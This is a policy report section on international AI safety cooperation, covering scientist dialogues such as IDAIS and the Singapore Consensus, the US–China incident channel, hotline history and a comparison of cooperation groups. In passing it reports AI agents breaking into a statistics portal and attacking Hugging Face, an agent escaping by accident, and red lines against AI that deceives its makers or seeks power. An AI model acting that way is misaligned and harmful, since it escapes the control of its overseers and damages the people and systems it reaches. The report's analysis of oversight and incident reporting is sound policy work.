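When an official suggests an idea in formal talks, other delegations may treat it as an offer. Unofficial talks avoid this problem and can include people whose governments barely speak to each other.

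### Advice for organisers

IAPS, the think tank that also advised the Network in 2024, published guidance on such meetings in 2023. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) had in mind a Track 2 meeting of mainly technical people, including at least some from American and Chinese institutions. They hoped that influential people would understand the risks of advanced AI better, and that the contacts could be a step towards a treaty or another form of official cooperation.

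They also saw three ways in which a dialogue could do harm:

- Participants may go home keener to build powerful AI than to make it safe.
- Critics may accuse them of helping an adversary or running their own foreign policy, which would cost safety-minded people influence.
- Someone may give away technical knowledge that helps a rival build stronger systems.

Much of the practical advice follows from these risks. Organisers should consider inviting people from third countries, so that the event looks less like a contest between two powers, and should meet somewhere both sides accept, such as Singapore or Switzerland. They should avoid dwelling on military uses, keep who said what confidential, and consider publishing a summary. Naming the participants makes a dialogue more credible but may keep some people away. Inviting the same people every time builds trust but reaches fewer people.

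Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American participants, as Soviet scientists did at the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings on nuclear weapons. Such ties may limit what a Chinese professor can say, but they may also make the professor a better messenger.

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, worried that discussions between rivals could leak knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or of how far a country's AI work has progressed. Even discussing safety research can carry the first risk. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it easier to steer, and so both safer and more useful to whoever owns it.

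They therefore suggested topics such as lessons from testing and audits, national regulation, and "red lines" (limits that developers should never cross). They also suggested safety methods that add little to a model's abilities, such as detecting when a system behaves abnormally. They did not try to settle how much leakage a lower risk of accidents would justify, and governments are likely to disagree about this.

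### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the series. Its head, Fynn Heide, co-wrote the 2023 IAPS guidance, which the dialogues mostly follow.

| Dialogue | Main proposal | Contact with officials |
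|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Shut down any AI system that crosses a red line | An OECD official took part |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | Meeting with senior Chinese officials |
| Venice, September 2024 | Treat AI safety as a "global public good"; prepare jointly for emergencies | Policymakers joined on the second day |
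| Shanghai, July 2025 | Stricter safety checks by developers; red lines that others can verify | Meeting with senior Chinese officials |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks | None reported |

In Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, the scientists agreed on a statement before presenting it to officials or other policymakers. This kept officials out of the drafting, so nobody could mistake the text for a negotiated one. But the separation was incomplete. A senior manager at Singapore's technology regulator signed the Venice statement, and an institute director from CAICT, a Chinese state research academy, signed the Shanghai one. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Guest and colleagues describe as a quasi-government organisation, co-hosted the Beijing dialogue, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*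 (2024).

There is little evidence of how officials responded to the statements. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but does not name them or mention any commitments they made. Outside reporting partly confirms that the Shanghai dialogue had access to officials. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reported that the city's Communist Party secretary met Geoffrey Hinton and other guests of the World AI Conference on 24 July, during the dialogue. The secretary is a powerful official, but this reception for conference guests may not be the meeting that IDAIS described.

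The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society, with Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories of the London statement predicted that within a year, criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors with few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities. The subject suited a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists because Washington and Beijing both have reason to fear such attackers, so the participants could discuss attacks without accusing each other's governments.

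The signatories asked for more information sharing than earlier dialogues had. They wanted governments and industry to exchange signs of AI-enabled attacks, including between the leading AI countries. They also wanted trusted defenders to get the most capable models early, so they could fix flaws before a wider release. For the most dangerous hacking abilities, they called for a "legal compact" that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delay. The scientists did not say in their statement who would run the exchange, and they had no power to create one.

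IDAIS has reached the third of the five levels of result, since scientists from several countries produced each statement together.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore dialogue included both officials and researchers from the start. More than 100 people from 11 countries met there on 26 April 2025, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* appeared on 8 May. Eight academics, including Bengio, Russell, Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, had circulated a draft, which the participants revised in writing and in person.

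The contributors, who gave their views as individuals, included staff of the British, Japanese, South Korean and French institutes, the EU's AI Office, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The list includes no US federal officials or Chinese ministry staff, so the United States and China took part mainly through their researchers.

The document sorts technical safety research into three areas. An AI agent that pays a company's bills can illustrate them:

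- **Risk assessment** measures how likely and how serious a harm is. Researchers might test how often a fraudster can trick the agent into paying a false invoice.
- **Development** covers defining what the system should do, building it to do that, and verifying the result before release.
- **Control** covers monitoring and intervention once the system is in use, such as an alarm for unusual payments and a reliable off-switch. It also includes tracking AI systems across the economy and preparing society for failures.

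None of these three areas is safe to share as a whole, so the drafters looked within each for "areas of mutual interest", meaning results that give a competitor little advantage and make everyone safer. They took the concept from work by Ben Bucknall and others on which research can be shared between rivals. The comparison is with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information.

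Examples include risk thresholds, the points at which a danger becomes serious enough to require action, and records of serious incidents. A country may also want to warn others that a new model could help criminals everywhere. But the methods testers used to draw out the dangerous ability may be too sensitive to share, because someone else could use them to do the same.

That line is sensible and resembles the one Guest and Williams drew a year earlier. But a rival who receives the warning without the method has to trust it or repeat the work, and rivals tend not to trust each other.

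The group met again in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, and a second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, came out in July. All four founders of IDAIS were on its steering committee. Chinese participation widened to include CAICT and companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. An official from India's technology ministry contributed, but the list of contributors still has no US federal official.

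The new edition makes societal resilience a fourth area, separate from control, because misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The report draws on developers' practices and on rules from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. The Network left agents out of its guidance the same month.

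The contributors acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and conclude that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A research agenda cannot provide those incentives. Both editions are joint products, the third level of result, but it is unknown whether any government or company has changed the research it funds because of them.

### Closed meetings without a joint statement

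The Forum for Cooperation on AI publishes less formal results. Before its July 2026 dialogue, participants received a briefing on the summer's AI summits and a list of questions. Afterwards, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) summarised the discussion without attributing views to anyone.

Participants spoke more bluntly about several governments' projects than an official easily could at a press conference. They described China's planned World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had signed up to, as more about appearances than commitments. Several questioned what Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains, had to offer its members. They also doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. The doubts about September look justified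 so far, since the Security Council's meeting on AI that month ended without an agreement.

On safety, some participants suggested separating what developers should tell the public from what they should tell only institutions and evaluators. They generally wanted more independent evaluators besides the government institutes, and several thought testing should continue after a model's release.

This is reasonable evidence for the second level of result, an exchange of information, although it comes from the host. The summary is anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether a view came from an official who could act on it. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which states that donations do not influence its findings. Guest and colleagues recommend funding that does not make a dialogue look biased towards the United States or China. Money from four American companies could be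 a problem if the Forum wanted Chinese participants to see it as neutral.

The Athens Roundtable held its seventh edition in London on 4 December 2025. More than 140 people attended, and 36 experts from 12 countries joined a closed session on serious AI incidents. The experts came from governments, safety institutes, leading AI companies, universities and international organisations, including the OECD and UNESCO. The organisers transcribed the session, removed the names and published an account in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which is much more detailed than the Forum's account.

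The experts found three disagreements about what counts as an "incident". Some definitions require proven damage, while others include near misses. A case like the Medicare breach might not count under the first kind of definition but would count under the second. Some definitions cover only accidents and malfunctions, while others include deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended. People also disagree about whether a gradual harm, such as widespread job losses, can be an incident.

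Ideas with strong support included mandatory reporting of severe incidents, voluntary reporting of near misses, and international incident databases. The experts did not settle whether a company's disclosure should automatically lead to regulatory consequences. The Frontier Model Forum thinks that prospect would make companies disclose less.

They also warned that incidents mostly come to light through journalism, social media and lawsuits, and that the capacity to respond often exists only on paper. The German wiki and Medicare cases confirmed this in 2026, but there is no sign that anyone in Canberra had acted on the warning. The Future Society states that its recommendations are not a consensus of the participants, so the session counts as an exchange of information rather than a joint product.

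### From a dialogue to an official text

Red lines are the easiest idea to trace through these dialogues. The first IDAIS statement, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces, recommended defining them, and the Beijing statement proposed a list. The Venice text, in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, cites the Beijing list by name, which documents influence from one dialogue to the next. The Future Society then helped present a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for research into clear red lines for loss of control. None of these texts binds a government, and the last two could have taken a phrase as common as "red lines" from other sources.

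China's Global AI Governance Action Plan looks like a stronger example of the dialogues' influence, but no published document shows any. China released the plan at the World AI Conference in July 2025, within days of the IDAIS meeting in the same city. *Special Edition*, a newsletter's account of the conference, describes the plan's safety proposals as detailed and mentions Hinton's private meetings there. Scientists evidently had access to people in power, but a government plan takes longer than a few days to write, so any influence probably came from earlier meetings.

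About six weeks after the London dialogue, President Trump issued an executive order, dated 2 June 2026, that gives the government up to 30 days of access to the most capable models before release, if developers agree. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Both provisions resemble requests in the London statement. But the scientists had wanted testing backed by law, and the order rules out compulsory licensing and, as Brookings points out, does not directly mention testing. The models' growing hacking abilities would have pushed the scientists and the administration towards similar ideas even without any contact between them.

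Australia's plan for compulsory incident reporting also resembles what the Athens experts recommended. The Medicare breach explains it much better.

Official work has influenced the dialogues more clearly than they have influenced it. The Athens session built on a workshop of OECD experts three weeks earlier, and the session's recommendation of national incident databases cites one that India had already announced. The Singapore Consensus took much of its structure from the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned.

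Participants in the Forum's July dialogue thought that international bodies were converging on the same list of AI risks, partly because of that report and the UN panel's. Bengio chairs the report, co-chairs the panel, and helped found IDAIS and steer the Singapore Consensus, so when these texts agree, it is partly because the same people wrote them.

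## The United States–China AI dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, alongside a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

These talks are between only two governments, so they are not an international group of officials and researchers. But the two countries build most of the strongest AI models, and none of the larger official AI groups has the support of both. China is not a member of the Network, and the United States voted against the UN panel and declined to support the latest International AI Safety Report.

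### Two years between meetings

The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article. Several Chinese agencies played supporting roles, including the science ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates AI. The article suggests that Washington mainly wanted the talks to help manage the risks of AI, while Beijing wanted them to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had. Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* found "very limited consensus" and no agreement in China's account of the meeting.

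That August, China's account of talks between its top diplomat, Wang Yi, and the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, indicated that a second round of the dialogue would follow (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, 2024), but it did not take place. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

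After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described something narrower, a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected discussions within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that China had not yet decided which ministries to send and wanted technical rather than political talks.

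Officials met on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired the dialogue, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

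Economic officials had therefore taken over from the diplomats and security staff of 2024. On 8 October, a reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson suggested asking the responsible department (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). The trade mechanism gave the AI talks powerful chairmen and a regular series of meetings, but it meant the talks were held alongside disputes over tariffs and chips.

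Both governments confirm that they held the September talks, so the dialogue has reached the first of the five levels of result. There is less evidence that it has reached the second. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", but that description does not show what information the two sides shared.

### The American and Chinese accounts

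Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel at a summit in Washington a few days later. The two governments described them in almost the same sentences, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, but the United States promised the next exchange "by November" and China "in November". The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, though China used "AI" in its statement.

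These differences are small, and neither would stop anyone from sending a warning. But they suggest that writing a shared definition of an incident will take some effort, since the governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed to call the subject.

| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Bessent: talks on keeping powerful models from non-state actors | The leaders agreed to hold government talks on AI |
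| Washington, September | An "SI" dialogue, with the next exchange "by November", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI" dialogue, with the next exchange "in November", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November | Bessent: no major military operation without a human involved | Xi: the countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control |

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. Each side would promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in charge of them. The exchange on testing would overlap with the Network's work. Bessent said AI would be a main subject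 of the American talks in Shenzhen later that month, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) from 凤凰网, the website of the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix.

### Shenzhen and the November exchange

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

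China's version is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". A Chinese official could repeat that wording without accepting any specific limit on military operations. Neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

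An understanding about military decisions is also separate from the incident channel. There is no sign that the leaders settled any details of the channel in Shenzhen, and that work was left for the officials' next exchange. According to the Taiwanese report, the exchange was set for 27 November, and the two teams were discussing the agenda and who would attend. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described the exchange as due that month. As of early December, it is unknown whether the officials met on the 27th or what they produced.

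### What the governments have not defined

The public statements leave three basic matters open:

- **What counts as an incident.** Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.
- **Who answers.** Neither government has named the office or the people at its end.
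- **What follows an alert.** The statements do not explain what a government should do after receiving one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The first of these will probably be the hardest to settle. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests an alert might be due whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a Chinese statistics portal, as one did in Australia, would trigger an alert under Triolo's rule but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold could produce more alerts than staff can read, while a high one might leave the channel unused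 for years and give staff little practice before they need it.

It is also unclear whether the channel should cover deliberate attacks. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, counts them as one of two kinds of incident, the other being accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research. But an official who discovers an intrusion may not know which kind it is. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

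### How earlier hotlines performed

The two governments already have a hotline between Beijing and Washington and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. Karson and Koh, researchers at IAPS, the think tank that also advised the Network, reviewed the record of these links in their proposal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

| Event | What happened to the channel |
|---|---|
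| Bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered |
| Collision of American and Chinese military aircraft near Hainan, 2001 | Calls on the hotline again went unanswered |
| Visit to Taiwan by the US House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, 2022 | China left the defence link dormant and cancelled several related military talks |
| Chinese balloon over the United States, 2023 | China left the defence link dormant |

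The Belgrade case is the most worrying for an AI channel. The United States said it had bombed the embassy by mistake, and an incident channel is mainly meant for explaining a mistake before the other side treats it as an attack. Refusing to answer is also an easy way for a government to show anger, and an AI incident that did real damage would make people angry.

The defence link might be too slow even if the other side were willing to talk, because a call requires 48 hours' notice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were active there from 9 to 13 July, so a call requested when the attack began would have taken place about halfway through it.

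Karson and Koh add that the people on these lines lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means, and that the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures. At their September summit, the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The memorandum might make the defence link more reliable, but it would not add AI specialists to it.

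### Two designs from IAPS

IAPS has published two designs. Karson Elmgren worked on both, signing the proposal for a channel by first name only.

The larger design is a permanent US–China dialogue on AI risks and incidents (Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*). It would have four functions:

1. Agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
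2. Routinely share information on risks, incidents and each country's rules.
3. Set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents.
4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups, which the governments would introduce in phases. The subgroups would include technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and would cover civilian and military matters. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as autonomous ships.

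The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese defence officials meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. The agreement has lasted, but its record in crises is not especially reassuring. American and Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001, three years after it was signed, and China cancelled its meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

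The smaller design is a channel for urgent notices about AI incidents. Karson and Koh would limit it to events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. They would leave out slow problems, such as a model's gradual decline in performance. Their other main principles are:

- The channel carries technical facts and does not oblige either government to act on them.
- Participation is voluntary, which is why they prefer the word "notification" to "reporting".
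- It covers dangers to both countries, such as malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors and theft of models by third parties. Attacks that are clearly the work of a state go elsewhere.
- Civilian agencies run it, because military links are more likely to break down in a political dispute.
- Staff use it regularly for non-urgent exchanges, so that it works in an emergency.

Regular use seems the most valuable of these. Staff who have exchanged routine messages for a year will know whom to call and what the other side means by its terms, and a sudden silence would be informative. The calls of 1999 and 2001 went unanswered on a non-military hotline, which weakens the case for civilian agencies. Karson and Koh acknowledge that no US–China channel is immune to political shocks.

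The ban on discussing who was responsible may also be hard to keep. The most useful message in a crisis could be that an American company's AI agent had escaped by accident, which would reveal whose agent it was. The two governments would probably have to let a sender admit responsibility but still ban accusations.

The designs are compatible, since setting up notification procedures is one of the larger dialogue's four functions. The two sides could start with a small channel and add the definitions and reviews as they got used to each other.

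### Why only two countries

Karson and Koh give two reasons for keeping the channel bilateral. The United States and China lead in frontier AI, so many of the incidents that matter would originate with them. Having few parties also makes coordination easier and brings in fewer competing political agendas. The Network took more than two years after its founding statement to publish its first guidance, but two governments can agree on a message format and a telephone number much faster if they want to.

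Secrecy is another reason. President Trump told reporters after the September summit that he was "not looking to open it up", referring to America's lead in AI. A warning may reveal what a company's newest system can do or where its security failed, even if it doesn't reveal how the model works. A government reluctant to share this with one rival will be more reluctant to share it with eight other countries as well.

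A US–China channel has the obvious drawback of excluding everyone else. Neither Services Australia nor Hugging Face would have received a warning through it. Karson and Koh would allow more participants to join later. Until then, if an escaped agent reached another country's hospitals, that country would depend on Washington or Beijing to pass on the news.

### Would the governments know about an incident?

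A government can only warn another about incidents it knows about. Triolo argues that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. US state reporting laws are narrow, and OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach until at least 29 days after recording it. If the victim had been Chinese and OpenAI had not told the US government, a working hotline to Beijing would not have shortened that delay.

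Karson and Koh accept that reporting within both countries is underdeveloped, and that a government that knows too little about its own companies could confuse the other side. They reply that a bilateral channel takes time to set up and that waiting for mature reporting systems may take too long. That is a good argument for starting now, but it doesn't make the channel useful before the reporting improves. Until then, silence from the other side could mean that nothing had happened, that the government didn't know about an incident, or that it had chosen not to disclose one.

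Work on the channel may also help fill the gap, because an official who must answer a Chinese counterpart's question about an American model has a reason to ask the company for the facts. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri wants the dialogue to next cover what developers must do before releasing a system.

### Could disputes over chips stop the talks?

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The rule took effect on the day the leaders met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

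Intellectual property is another source of friction. Its protection was due to be near the top of the agenda at the September summit, Asia Times reported, and Chinese commentators suspected that Washington wanted talks because it feared falling behind. On 1 December China's commerce ministry complained that the US Treasury had imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets "without any factual basis" (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*). Bessent's department is therefore leading the American side of the AI dialogue while imposing sanctions on some of the companies the dialogue concerns.

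Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends limiting the dialogue to narrow, technical risks and discussing export controls separately. The two governments have instead made the dialogue part of their trade talks. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and if the truce lapses, the AI talks could end too.

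American officials might also worry that China will demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier bilateral channels. Karson and Koh reply that neither side can use a channel as leverage if both think they need it about equally, and they see some signs that both do. The Trump administration tightened its oversight of frontier models after Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has warned of "technological loss of control".

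The leaders discussed AI in November on the same day the new chip rule took effect, which gives their reply some support. But a working-level exchange is easier to postpone than a meeting of presidents, so confirmation that the officials met on 27 November would be better evidence that the talks can withstand these disputes.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. If he is right, that favours the smaller IAPS design, which would not require either country to slow down or share its technology.

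### Where researchers would sit

It is unclear whether any AI researcher has taken part in the official talks. The named leaders are a treasury secretary and a vice premier, and the public accounts of the September meeting do not list technical staff. China's reported wish for technical talks suggests that it may want specialists to take part.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, define thresholds and follow up. Without agencies that can do this, an official could pass on a warning about a stolen model but could not judge how dangerous the model was.

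In the smaller IAPS design, the State Department would lead the American side because it already helps run a centre for messages about nuclear risks. CAISI would supply technical knowledge, and one of its staff might serve as deputy director of a new AI centre. The Chinese foreign ministry would work with the CAC in a similar way, or the CAC would lead so that alerts reached technical experts sooner. This plan would give government specialists a permanent place, but it would depend on CAISI, which is short of people and money.

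The larger design would give university and company researchers a clearer role through its subgroups. Until the governments create something like it, these researchers can speak to the other country's officials mainly through unofficial dialogues such as IDAIS.

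## What the cases share and how design affected results

This table compares the cases in eleven rows, beginning with the seismologists' group of 1976. The last column gives the highest level of result that public evidence supports: the group met (1), exchanged information (2), made a joint product (3), had that product used (4) or changed a decision (5). The last two rows, included for comparison, each involve only two governments.

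| Case | Members | Mandate | Secrecy | Secretariat | Rhythm | Output | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts | About 30 states from both Cold War blocs | Seismic monitoring | Public reports | UN staff, scientific secretary | Four weeks a year | Reports, three large trials | 4, probably 5 |
| The Network | Nine countries and the EU | Testing methods | Closed meetings, public guidance | None; Britain coordinates | Every few months | Three joint tests, one guide | 3, part of 4 |
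| International AI Safety Report | Nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Survey of research | Public reports | UK AISI and Mila | Yearly, with updates | Five publications | 3, part of 4 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN states | Non-military AI | Public reports | UN | Yearly, with briefs | One report, one brief | 3 |
| Five Eyes guidance | 5 countries (18 in 2023) | Security of AI systems | Public advice, private evidence | None named | One or two texts a year | Joint guidance | 3 |
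| AI Partnership for Defense | 16 countries | Military use of AI | Mostly closed | Pentagon AI office | About twice a year until 2025 | None published | 1 |
| IDAIS | Chinese and Western scientists | Extreme risks | Closed talks, public statements | Safe AI Forum | Every five to ten months | Five statements | 3 |
| Singapore Consensus | Researchers and some officials | Research priorities | Public | Academic steering committee | Yearly | Two editions | 3 |
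| Forum for Cooperation on AI, Athens Roundtable | Officials and experts | AI policy, incidents | Anonymous summaries | Non-profits | Varies | Summaries | 2 |
| US and British tests of company models | Two institutes and the companies | Flaws in models and safeguards | Closed until repair | The institutes | Weekly at times | Private reports | 5 |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | AI risks and incidents | Closed | None announced | Two confirmed meetings since 2024 | None published | 1 |

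Only two rows, the Group of Scientific Experts and the American and British testers, are clearly above level 3. These groups differ in size, secrecy and speed, but each had someone ready to use its results. Treaty negotiators needed a seismic network, and the companies' engineers could repair a flaw within a day. Most of the other groups address governments or organisations in general, and nobody in particular has to respond.

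### Small or universal membership

If every pair of members needs its own agreement about what to exchange, a group of n members needs n(n − 1)/2 agreements, or 45 for ten members and 435 for thirty. A single agreement that everyone signs can replace them all, so large groups have good reason to want one. But everyone then receives the same material, so members will probably hold back anything they wouldn't tell the member they trust least.

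Secrets are a reason to stay small. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of leaking a given secret, and one member's leak doesn't make another's more or less likely. The chance that at least one of n members leaks it is then:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

That is about 4% for two members, 18% for ten and 45% for thirty. The 2% is invented, so the figures illustrate only how risk grows with size. They change a good deal if the assumptions fail:

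- If one of the ten members has a 20% chance of leaking and the others 2%, the group's risk is 33%. Choosing members carefully can matter more than counting them.
- If all the members keep the secret on one server, and a break-in there is the only danger, the risk is the same for two members as for thirty.
- If ten members share five secrets, each with its own independent 2% risk per member, the chance that at least one gets out is 64%.
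- If people in a large group are less careful because nobody could trace a leak to them, the 2% is too low for thirty members. At 4% each, the group's risk is 71%.

A group can avoid much of the problem by sending all thirty members a warning without the technical details, and the details to only two. The risk that the details leak is then about 4% again, provided the warning doesn't reveal them.

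Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, worked out a division of this kind for the Network. For each item, she asks whether it could contain a company's secrets and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. Testing standards, testing software and lessons on running an institute pass easily. Forecasts and detailed test methods need case-by-case decisions. By default, she would keep pre-release test results and detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies out of the Network, though two trusted allies might still share them.

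Most of the Network's published guidance is the kind of information Thurnherr considers easy to share. The American and British institutes test unreleased models outside the Network. Thurnherr also counts definitions of an AI incident as easy to share, but agreeing on one has proved much harder. Bengio was still asking the Security Council for a common definition in September 2026.

The way governments have gained access to the newest models supports keeping sensitive work in small groups. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). UK AISI published findings six days later. Other governments then wanted to learn from the British work, and Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI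 security, minister says* (2026) named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners. But a country in a small group can still lose access. In July a parliamentary committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

The seismologists' group is the main evidence against keeping groups small, because about 30 states took part and it reached the highest level of any multilateral case. But its members exchanged earthquake recordings, which were not very sensitive. The US–China dialogue has only two members and has published no product. The number of members therefore explains little by itself, and the sensitivity of the material seems a better guide to how many countries should receive it.

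### Government or independent authors

Governments appointed the seismologists who wrote the reports, and the group adopted its 1984 report unanimously, as its chairman told the Conference on Disarmament. Dahlman thinks this official status made it easier for states to send experts and to pay for stations and trials. That was a large advantage because the group's design needed equipment all over the world, and independent professors can't commit a government to building a seismic station.

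Independent authors find it easier to finish a text on a disputed subject. The United States could have blocked the 2026 International AI Safety Report under the seismologists' consensus rule, but Bengio's team published it without American support. The UN's AI panel produced its preliminary report about four months after its first meeting. The UN-backed climate panel, whose member governments have much more say over its reports, takes six or seven years per cycle, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The longer cycle allows much more thorough review. The AI panel is faster partly because it does less checking, since its thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

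A panel that is independent of governments can still depend on companies for evidence. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* objects that the UN panel warned about developers assessing their own systems, then relied heavily on evidence from developers for its claims about what AI can do. Government institutes can at least run their own tests when a company gives them access.

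*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, an Oxford analysis from the negotiations over the panel, treats the choice between government and independent authors as a balance between rigour and legitimacy. The cases suggest that the choice also depends on who has to act next. Government authors suit a system that governments must build and run, while independent authors suit an assessment of evidence that governments dispute, as long as nobody mistakes it for an agreement between those governments.

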